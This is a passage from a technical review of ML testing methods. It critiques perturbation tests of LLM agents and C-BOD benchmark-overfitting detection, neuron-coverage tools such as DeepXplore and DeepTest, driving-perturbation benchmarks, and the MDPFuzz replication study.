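The cap also hides any improvement, including one from a rewording that gives away part of the answer. Even if rewording has no effect on an agent, its average score will be slightly below 1, because lucky runs still count as 1 while unlucky ones count as less.

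### Variation between identical runs

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail it when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Results still varied, because rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers can affect the output. They measured consistency as

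$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

This variation can look like the effect of a perturbation. If a task has success probability $p$, two independent runs give different results with probability

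$$2p(1-p) = \frac{1-(2p-1)^2}{2}$$

A consistency of 0.6 therefore means that about 20% of tasks change result from one run to the next without any perturbation.

As a made-up example, suppose an agent with this consistency does 100 tasks once with the original requests and once with reworded ones. If the rewording has no effect, about ten tasks should go from success to failure and about ten from failure to success. Suppose instead that 20 go from success to failure and 8 go from failure to success. A tester who looked only at the 20 new failures would blame the rewording for all of them, although about ten would be expected even if the rewording had no effect.

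McNemar's test compares the two directions. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that succeed only with the original wording and $c$ the number that succeed only with the new one. If the rewording has no effect, each changed result is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-8)^2}{20+8} \approx 5.1$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 2% of the time, so the rewording probably did harm. If the counts had been 13 and 9, the success rate would still have fallen by four points, but chance would have produced a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

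The number of tasks matters as well as the number of runs. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets. Each model attempted every task twice with each of two agent designs, both with and without tool faults, which gave 160 runs on the original requests and 160 on altered ones. The altered requests included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. With them, successful runs fell from 155 to 141 for Gemini and from 152 to 142 for GPT-4o.

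If Gemini's runs were independent, its drop of 8.75 points would be about three times the standard error. But each set of 160 runs covers only 20 tasks, with eight runs of each, so two tasks with faulty rewordings could account for all 14 extra failures. Some of the paper's other figures are also doubtful. It reports that one agent design succeeded in 87.5% of travel runs without faults. With five travel tasks run twice each, there would be 10 such runs at each level of rewording and 30 across all three levels, and 87.5% of either total isn't a whole number.

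### The Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) uses McNemar's test to look for benchmark overfitting. Its Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD) tests models that answer questions in a single step, without tools. A model can score higher on a public benchmark by memorising the answers or, as *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out, just by learning the benchmark's statistical regularities. C-BOD aims to detect reliance on the benchmark's usual phrasing.

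The main experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects. A second language model reworded each question but left the answer options unchanged. Cohen-Inger and colleagues then had another model check that the meaning was the same, corrected the 1% to 2% of rewordings that failed, and reviewed about a fifth of the questions by hand.

The null hypothesis is that rewording a question is as likely to change a model's answer from right to wrong as from wrong to right. C-BOD calculates $\chi^2$ from $b$ and $c$ as above and reports overfitting if $b$ is larger than $c$ and the probability of such a result by chance is below 5%.

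C-BOD flagged 22 of 27 openly available models when Claude 3.5 Haiku did the rewording and 20 when DeepSeek did. It also flagged all five GPT models tested. The drops in score were small. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35% and GPT-4o-mini from 74.96% to 72.37%. The average drop of 2.75% in the abstract covers only the models with a significant drop. The average for all 27 open models was 2.15% with Claude's rewordings and 1.87% with DeepSeek's. These averages are percentages of the original score, so the drops in percentage points are smaller.

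With so many questions, even a small difference can be statistically significant. C-BOD flagged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered 102 fewer questions correctly, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. The results table also contains errors. It shows Gemma-12B's accuracy rising from 68.71% to 68.77% but lists 320 fewer correct answers.

Among the open models, larger and more accurate ones tended to lose more accuracy. Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret this as larger models relying more on the benchmark's phrasing, but weak models also have fewer correct answers to lose. For example, the smallest Llama model answered 28% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The GPT models don't follow the trend, since GPT-5-mini was the most accurate of the five and had the smallest drop.

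### Testing with adversarial examples

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) tests a different null hypothesis, that an image classifier is statistically independent of its test set. The hypothesis would be false if developers had trained on the test images or repeatedly adjusted the classifier to do better on them. If it is true, the test-set error rate is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new images.

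Their method looks for small shifts, of up to five pixels in each direction, that make the classifier get an image wrong. If several shifts work, it picks the one with the most confident error. Images that the classifier already gets wrong stay where they are. This raises the error rate of any classifier that has such weaknesses, whether or not it has overfitted, so the method gives each error a weight to compensate:

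$$\hat{R}_g = \frac{w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \cdots + w_m e_m}{m} \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test images and $x'_i$ is image $i$ after any shift. The value $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier gets $x'_i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $n_i$ counts the neighbouring images that the search would move onto $x'_i$. The more images the search would move onto the same image, the less an error on that image counts. Testers also use this kind of importance weighting to estimate the rates of rare failures.

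To see how the weights work, suppose that only four equally likely images exist, each a slightly shifted copy of the one before. The classifier gets only the fourth wrong, so its true error rate is 25%. The search moves the third image onto the fourth, so errors there get a weight of one half. If the test set contains all four images, the weighted error rate is $(0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 25\%$, the same as the true rate.

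Now suppose the test set contains only the first three images and the developers adjusted the classifier until it got all of them right. The ordinary error rate is 0%, but the weighted rate is $0.5/3$, or about 17%. The gap suggests that the classifier depends on the test set.

With real data, some gap will arise by chance. Let $\hat{R}_S$ be the ordinary error rate on the test set. The test rejects independence if

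$$|\hat{R}_g - \hat{R}_S| > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2k}{m}} + \frac{4.5\,k}{m} \qquad\text{with}\qquad k = \ln\frac{3}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the weighted and ordinary error on each image, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. The 4.5 is three times the range of that difference, which is 1.5.

Werpachowski and colleagues applied this test to classifiers for ImageNet, a large image benchmark. As a check, they first ran it on the classifier VGG16 using the 1.27 million images it was trained on, and the test rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. They found no evidence of overfitting to the test images, with a $p$-value of 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for a test that combined 120 separately trained copies of another classifier, ResNet50.

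This result doesn't rule out overfitting to the test set, because the method needs a lot of data. The method could not detect that VGG16 had trained on a set of images when it was given samples of them about as large as the test set. It also failed to detect this on the full training set when the search used random shifts or the smallest shift that caused an error.

The method also assumes that a shifted image is as likely to occur in the world as the original, so it can't be used on benchmarks with centred objects, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. The method would be hard to apply to reworded questions, because calculating the weights would require knowing how likely each wording is.

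### Memorised wording or harder wording?

C-BOD has no weights to correct for perturbations that make the questions harder. A model that had never seen MMLU could still do worse on the reworded questions if they were less clear. A significant drop therefore shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it memorised the original questions.

Some of the published rewordings look harder than the originals. One question asks which option is not a characteristic of bacteria, and its rewording asks which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". The new wording is more convoluted and changes the meaning, because something can be characteristic of bacteria without defining them. Cohen-Inger and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a template containing the word "not", but a reader who had learned no template could also find the new version harder.

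In a mathematics example, the original problem divides seven by the reciprocal of an integer, and the new version divides seven by the integer itself. These are different equations, and neither has a whole-number solution as printed.

The instructions for rewording could have made such problems more common. They called for the same level of readability but forbade making the text simpler or clearer, so a rewording that didn't match the original's readability was more likely to make the question harder than easier.

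Cohen-Inger and colleagues report similar trends on a second benchmark, GPQA, which they chose partly because they thought models were less likely to have seen its questions in training. These results don't settle the question, but if the authors are right about the training data, the similar trends favour harder wording as the explanation.

A better control would use new questions, written in the same style after the model's training data was collected. Testers would reword both sets in the same way. If rewording lowered accuracy by 3 points on the public questions and 2 points on the new ones, only the 1-point difference would be evidence of overfitting to the public benchmark. Testers could also make the wording easier, as in the simplified Atari games, so that added difficulty could not explain a drop.

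C-BOD can also miss overfitting. It leaves the answer options unchanged, so a model that had memorised which option is correct could ignore the question, as some robot arms ignored their instructions, and still get the same score. C-BOD can also miss overfitting if a model has trained on reworded test questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model with 13 billion parameters could match GPT-4's scores after such training.

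Such training could make a model less sensitive to wording, and so make its overfitting harder for C-BOD to detect. When the training data is available, testers can search it directly. The research group LMSYS (2023) describes a method that finds the training items most similar to each test question and uses a language model to check whether any of them rewords it.

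## Steering networks and neuron coverage

The tests described so far check a system's results. Software engineers also commonly measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never execute. But a line can work for one input and fail for another, so high coverage is only limited reassurance.

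### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly the same arithmetic runs on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks and found that ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each. A network's behavior depends on the weights it learned in training, so *DeepXplore* counted the neurons that inputs activated instead of the lines of code they executed.

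A neuron is a small unit that combines the outputs of earlier neurons into a single number. A test activates a neuron if that number exceeds a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of tests, and $out(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. *DeepXplore* prints the formula with "for all $x$", which would count only neurons that every test activates, but its text makes clear that activation by one test is enough to count a neuron.

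Raising the activation threshold lowers neuron coverage, so a coverage figure means little unless the threshold is given. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random road images covered between 2.5% and 3.9% of the neurons in three steering networks. With the default threshold of 0, the DeepXplore tool started from 12 images and reached 100% coverage in about ten seconds. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, which turn visual features into a steering command, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate.

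### DeepXplore: images on which networks disagree

The three steering networks were versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Pei and colleagues trained them on 101,396 images from a Udacity self-driving challenge, each paired with the angle a human driver had chosen.

DeepXplore doesn't need the correct answer for each image because it uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. If one network turns left and the others turn right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong.

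1. Take a seed image on which all the networks agree.
2. Pick one network $j$ at random, and a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects the objective below, and change the image in the direction that increases it.
4. Repeat until network $j$ disagrees with the others, then save the image and update the list of activated neurons.

The objective is

$$obj(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

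where $c$ is the answer that all the networks gave for the seed image and $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ now gives it. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer and the second pushes network $j$ away from it. The third rewards a higher output $f_n(x)$ from the inactive neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. This version of the formula is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers.

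To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues set three limits on what each step could change. Under the lighting limit, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The second limit confines the changes to one small rectangle, and the third to several tiny dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

From 2,000 seed images, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three steering networks. All three had scored above 99.9% on unaltered test images, with the score defined as one minus the mean squared error in the steering angle. In one example, a network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. As with other guided searches, these counts are not failure rates. The oracle also misses any error all three networks share, which matters because they learned from the same recordings.

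Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term separately, on networks that classify handwritten digits. Adding it raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points in three runs and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between each new image and its seed, which doesn't capture how much the new images differed from one another.

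### DeepTest: the same road in the rain

DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) removed that requirement by comparing one network's outputs for an original image and an altered version. For example, adding rain to a picture of a road should barely change the steering angle. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation because it links the outputs for two related inputs without specifying what either output should be.

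DeepTest applies nine transformations to test images: brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rain, rotation, scaling, shearing and sideways or vertical shifts. It favours combinations that activate new neurons, using an activation threshold of 0.2. Tian and colleagues applied it to three of the best networks from the Udacity challenge and reported thousands of errors. Combining transformations doubled neuron coverage on average compared with the original test images.

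DeepTest reports that changes in neuron coverage correlated with changes in the steering angle, and cites this as support for using coverage to guide the search for test inputs. The correlation shows that coverage responds to what the network does, but not that coverage is higher when the network does something wrong.

The metamorphic relation suits some transformations better than others. Adding rain to an image doesn't move the road, but shifting the image sideways moves the lane within it, and a good driver who saw that view might well steer differently. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) also object, in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, that DeepTest's rotations, shifts and shears don't correspond to realistic driving scenarios.

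Neither tool let a network drive. Both papers describe crashes, but these are inferences from steering commands on recorded images.

### Full coverage with no new driving behaviour

In a made-up network with four neurons, tests can reach 100% neuron coverage while barely checking the steering. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to the left and right lane lines, neuron 3 to a bright sky and neuron 4 to a dark road. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds 0.2.

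| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on a straight road, noon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 75% |
| Centred on a straight road, dusk | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Drifting towards the left line, noon | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of neurons 1 and 2, and suppose the network steers to the right by $20(h_1 - h_2)$ degrees. It correctly drives straight ahead in the first two images, which are enough to complete the coverage. In the third image it steers 12° to the right, back towards the centre of the lane.

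A network with the sign reversed steers to the right by $20(h_2 - h_1)$ degrees. It also drives straight ahead in the first two images, so it passes the same tests with the same 100% coverage. In the third image it steers 12° to the left and leaves the lane. A fuzzer that saves only inputs that raise coverage would not keep this image as a seed.

Counting combinations of active neurons wouldn't help, because the third image activates the same three neurons as the first, but at different strengths. Real networks can have the same problem. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding faulty behaviour in unusual cases after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

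High coverage is particularly poor evidence against overfitting. Coverage counts only the network's own neurons, which respond to what it learned from its training data. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set might therefore score highly because it has the same biases as the training set. If every training image shows a dry road, the network may have no neuron for wet roads, in which case leaving them out of the tests would not lower the coverage score.

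### Four studies of whether coverage finds faults

Li and colleagues made an early case against coverage in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Across sets of natural images (ones no attack had altered), they found no correlation between a set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong. They also found that adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to cause an error, exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage measures divide up. On this view, tools like DeepXplore find faults because they search for errors, and the rise in coverage is incidental.

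Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 on two standard sets of small images, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on each method's adversarial examples to produce another 75. They calculated eight coverage measures and two robustness measures for every network. One robustness measure estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter the classifier's answer.

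To compare the measures, they used Kendall's rank correlation. In its simplest form, it takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with higher coverage is also more robust. If this is true of $C$ pairs and false of $D$ pairs, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Dong and colleagues found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and raising coverage did not help make networks more robust. The coverage measures did correlate with one another, so agreement among several of them adds little evidence.

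*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a tester deliberately raises coverage, which a correlation across networks can't show. The study added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to two well-known attack methods. In most of its experiments, higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, less natural images, and wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. There was an earlier hint of the drop in detected faults in DeepXplore's digit experiment, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements.

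In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided test generation with ordinary gradient-based attacks. The attacks found more faults, and retraining on the inputs they generated improved robustness more. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), repeated the comparison with four datasets and nine networks, including a larger network and higher-resolution images, and confirmed both findings.

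These four studies mainly concern image classifiers and deliberate attacks, so they are indirect evidence about steering. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) studied a task closer to driving, the detection of people in crowded scenes. They altered images by changing properties such as brightness or sharpness, or by attacking the network, and saved those that sharply reduced its accuracy. In some tests, they saved an image only if it also raised coverage. Retraining on the saved images made the network more robust, with average relative gains of 26% to 64% for different kinds of change, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement contributed.

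### The case for coverage

Supporters of coverage can reply that the original measure was too crude. Later versions record how strongly each neuron responds. The best known, $k$-multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

In the four-neuron example, suppose each neuron's range is 0 to 1 and $k$ is 5. The first two images reach 8 of the 20 sections, or 40%. The third moves neuron 2 into a new section and raises coverage to 45%, so a fuzzer would now save it. But finer measures also reward trivial differences. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *NPC* that these measures require a huge number of tests, many of which exercise nearly the same decision.

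Xie and colleagues instead measure coverage of the paths by which a network reaches its decisions. Their method works backwards from an answer to find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to it. When they suppressed the outputs of these neurons, the network's answer changed in 98.9% of cases on average. They report that path coverage can distinguish test sets of equal size that contain different numbers of natural errors, which earlier measures failed to do in the study by Li and colleagues. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, similarly count only neurons that matter to the network's decisions.

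The developers of these measures ran the evaluations themselves, and independent checks of other measures have been less favourable. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several measures and found many of them insensitive to how varied a test set was and how many faults it could detect. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined sign-sign coverage, which records whether a change in one neuron's sign causes a change in the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, sets with a larger share of adversarial images tended to score lower (correlation −0.54).

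In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a coverage measure called NLC, based on how neurons' outputs vary together, and reported strong results. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure. Adding a test can lower the score, and running the same tests in a different order can change it. The 2026 paper also questions how the original evaluation decided which test sets were better, and so whether its results were valid.

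The best evidence for coverage-guided testing comes from its critics. Yan and colleagues found that retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the faults that coverage-guided tools had found. They suspected that the coverage-guided tools used types of image change that gradient methods can't produce. The 2022 replication removed those types, and the retraining still did not repair the faults. Relying only on gradient-based attacks may therefore leave some faults in place, which supports using both kinds of tool. It doesn't show that a coverage score measures how thorough the tests were, since the coverage-guided tools may have found different faults because they searched differently.

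Neuron coverage on single images does not measure how a controller behaves over time. Some later fuzzers, such as MDPFuzz, measure coverage of state sequences instead.

### Image perturbations while the car is driving

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured failures directly instead of using neuron coverage. They collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier papers and kept 32. They removed those that made a road scene invalid, such as turning it upside down. They also removed zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image. The faster simulator allowed only 33.3 milliseconds, so the delay could have caused failures unrelated to the blur itself.

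The study tested two systems, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels every pixel in a single image as road, vehicle and so on, and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well its labels overlap with the correct ones. DAVE-2, which controlled both steering and speed in this study, drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it faced every perturbation at five strengths on ten roads, making 50 runs per perturbation. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, DAVE-2 completed every road.

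The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five strengths. SegFormer did not take the tests with shifted or resized images.

| Perturbation | SegFormer overlap (0.66 if unperturbed) | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | – | 20% | 64% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Scrambled image frequencies | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
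| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Resized image | – | 70% | 46% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise (fine grain) | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Zigzag lines made the steering less smooth, but they caused no failures in either simulator and did not change SegFormer's score. The paper's introduction, however, states that all the perturbations exposed failures.

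Results often differed between the two simulators. Snow caused 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car, while changing the contrast caused five in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the physics, because Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the car more directly. The networks also differed, since each simulator had its own DAVE-2 trained on driving in that simulator. A ranking of perturbations from one simulator is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking in another.

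The kind of failure matters too. In Donkey Car, all 27 failures with stronger colours were timeouts, meaning the car stayed in its lane but drove too slowly. In Udacity, all 38 failures with false colours were lane departures, which would be far more dangerous on a real road.

These failures are only moderate evidence of overfitting. The researchers set the maximum strength just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene themselves, so some of the strongest tests may have removed information that any driver would need. Averages over five strengths don't separate those tests from the mild ones.

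In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave a version of DAVE-2 extra training on perturbed images from two new roads, then tested it on 15 other roads in Udacity's simulated weather. Success rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain, so many of the original failures were avoidable. But the perturbed images included artificial fog and snow, so the weather was not entirely new. Success in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, so the extra roads may have helped too. A third version, trained on the new roads without perturbations, would have separated the two effects.

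The largest reported gain in success rate, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably an error. The same table lists seven failures before retraining, which would be a success rate of 53% on 15 roads.

### Do errors on single images predict driving failures?

Single-image tests are cheap, so it would be convenient if they predicted how a network drives. There are good reasons to doubt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car travels at 10 metres per second and receives 20 commands per second. One network's heading is wrong by 3°, alternately to the left and to the right. Each error moves the car about 2.6 cm sideways and the next one moves it back. Another network always heads 1° too far to the left. Its average error is only a third as large, but after five seconds the car is

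$$50 \text{ m} \times \sin(1°) \approx 0.87 \text{ m}$$

off course. The second network might notice the approaching lane line and correct itself, but a test on separate images can't show whether it would.

Lambertenghi and colleagues write that earlier work showed that testing on single images is inadequate for revealing failures of the whole driving system. They cite three studies, including *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

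Their own results seem to support this. Poisson noise reduced SegFormer's overlap from 0.66 to 0.50 but caused only one failure in DAVE-2's 100 runs. Snow barely affected SegFormer but caused 37 DAVE-2 failures. However, the single-image and driving tests used different networks, tasks and scenes, so the mismatch may only mean that SegFormer is sensitive to noise and DAVE-2 to snow.

A proper comparison would use one network for both tests. Testers would measure how much each perturbation changes DAVE-2's steering on recorded images, then check whether the perturbations that change it most also cause the most failures when the network drives. Much of the data may already exist, because the benchmark's software can log the original image, the perturbed image and the car's actions during each run.

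## MDPFuzz and its replication

Neuron coverage describes how a network responds to single inputs, but a controller often fails through a series of decisions. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presents a fuzzer that runs the controller in a simulator and measures coverage of the state sequences it passes through. The published version appeared in 2022 at ISSTA, a software testing conference, and other researchers have since extended the method or used it as a baseline.

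Pang and colleagues first checked how often isolated wrong decisions lead to a crash. They took a controller that had won one track of a driving competition in the CARLA simulator and forced its steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Each run lasted ten seconds and contained 100 decisions. Forcing one decision per run caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and forcing half of the decisions caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. A test on single images would have counted every forced decision as an error, even though the controller usually recovered.

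MDPFuzz counts a run as a failure only if it ends in a crash, such as a collision or a fall. It changes only the initial state, because changing a frame in the middle of a run could create a sequence that would never occur. In CARLA, it changes the starting positions and angles of 100 vehicles. In BipedalWalker, it changes the order of flat ground, stairs and other obstacles.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

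MDPFuzz needs no access to the network's internals. It uses only the states, the total reward and whether the run crashed.

1. Sample random initial states for two hours. These are the seed inputs in the pool.
2. Run the controller from each seed and record the total reward and the sequence of states. Run it again from a slightly altered copy to measure the seed's sensitivity.
3. Choose a seed from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
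4. Mutate the seed and run the controller from the new state.
5. If the run crashes, save the new state as a finding. Otherwise, add it to the pool if its total reward was lower than the original seed's or its sequence of states was unfamiliar.
6. Return to step 3 until 12 hours have passed.

The sensitivity of a seed $s_0$ is the change in total reward $r$ divided by the size of the small random change $\Delta$ that caused it:

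$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r(s_0) - r(s_0 + \Delta)|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

If the pool contains three seeds with sensitivities of 2, 6 and 12, the total is 20, so MDPFuzz chooses them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It chooses the third most often because small changes to that seed have large effects, and one of them may cause a crash.

The lower-reward rule lets the search approach a crash in several steps. A car that starts a little closer to a parked lorry might brake hard and earn less reward without hitting it. MDPFuzz keeps that starting position, and a later mutation may move the car closer still. This works only if reward falls as danger rises. A car stuck safely in traffic may also earn little reward, and the fuzzer would keep its starting position too.

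### Coverage of state sequences

The simplest way to tell whether a sequence is unfamiliar is to compare it with all the earlier ones, but this gets slower as they accumulate. Comparing a new sequence with 3,000 stored ones from CARLA took Pang and colleagues 157 seconds. They instead estimated how likely the new sequence was, given the earlier ones, which took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many there were.

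Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the controller chooses its action from the current state, the probability density of a whole sequence is a product of single steps. For a run with $M$ states,

$$p(s_0, \ldots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

A low value means the sequence is unlike the earlier ones. MDPFuzz treats a sequence as unfamiliar if the value is below a threshold $\tau$, which Pang and colleagues set to 0.01.

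The formula requires only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. MDPFuzz estimates each with a Gaussian mixture model, which adds up several bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each bell $\mathcal{N}$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $\phi_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Pang and colleagues used $K = 10$ bells. For a walking robot, one bell might cover upright postures and another the middle of a stride. The model for pairs can also detect an unusual movement between two ordinary postures.

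When MDPFuzz finds an unfamiliar sequence, it adjusts the bells slightly towards the new states. It updates running averages, in which each new state has a weight proportional to $\gamma = 0.01$, so it doesn't need to refit the models to all the old data. In an example from the paper, the update raises a new sequence's value from 0.008 to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer count as unfamiliar.

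### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five controllers and found 598 crashes. In CARLA, 3,587 mutations led the competition winner to crash 164 times. In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, 530,805 mutations led to only 80 crashes.

The MDPFuzz paper tests whether coverage helps by comparing the full fuzzer with a version that adds states to the pool only when the reward falls. It reports that the full version found more crashes. On ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. According to the paper, the simpler version then ran out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Running out of seeds is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which never removes a seed from the pool.

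The original evaluation didn't report how many crashes random testing would have found. On BipedalWalker, 1.93% of MDPFuzz's mutations caused a crash (129 of 6,695). Years later, Kang and colleagues ran random tests and found distinct crashes at almost the same rate, 1.81%. The two studies used different software, so this is only a hint that the original fuzzer may have gained little over random testing on BipedalWalker.

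### Faults in the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tried to reproduce these results with the published code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to each initial state instead of a copy. The state changed during the run, so the pool ended up with final states, and runs started from them were likely to be very short. The same code calculated the altered states for the sensitivity measurement but never ran the controller from them. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

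The code also differed from the published method. It capped each fraction in the coverage formula at 1. It updated the model for single states using only the first state of a run, and the model for pairs using 10% of the pairs. Pang and colleagues told the replicators that the second change was a compromise between speed and accuracy.

The version without coverage existed only for BipedalWalker. It still calculated coverage, which slowed it down, but didn't use the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used a baseline like this for every controller.

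The replicators corrected the bugs, wrote the missing baselines and repeated the comparison three times for each of four cases. MDPFuzz without coverage found more failures in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, while full MDPFuzz found more in CARLA. When they left the faulty pool in place for Coop Navi, full MDPFuzz found more failures there too, as in the original paper. This suggests that the pool bug was already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

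### The re-implementation

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from the published description. They added random testing and three new tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a taxi on a grid and landing a spacecraft. They gave each method 5,000 tests, so the version without coverage could not do better just by being faster. They repeated every experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

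The simpler version found 175% more failures than full MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, though results there varied widely between repetitions, and 33% more on CARLA. In the other five tasks, the two versions found similar numbers of failures. The paper's conclusion that the simpler version "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz is therefore too strong, but coverage did not clearly help in any task. CARLA is the least certain case, because coverage helped in the corrected original code but hurt in the rewritten code.

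Coverage also slowed testing. Except in CARLA, calculating it took longer than running the controller, so total time more than doubled. Each CARLA test takes many seconds, so the extra calculation is barely noticeable there. A company with a slow simulator would lose little time by using coverage, but it would have no good reason to expect coverage to find more failures.

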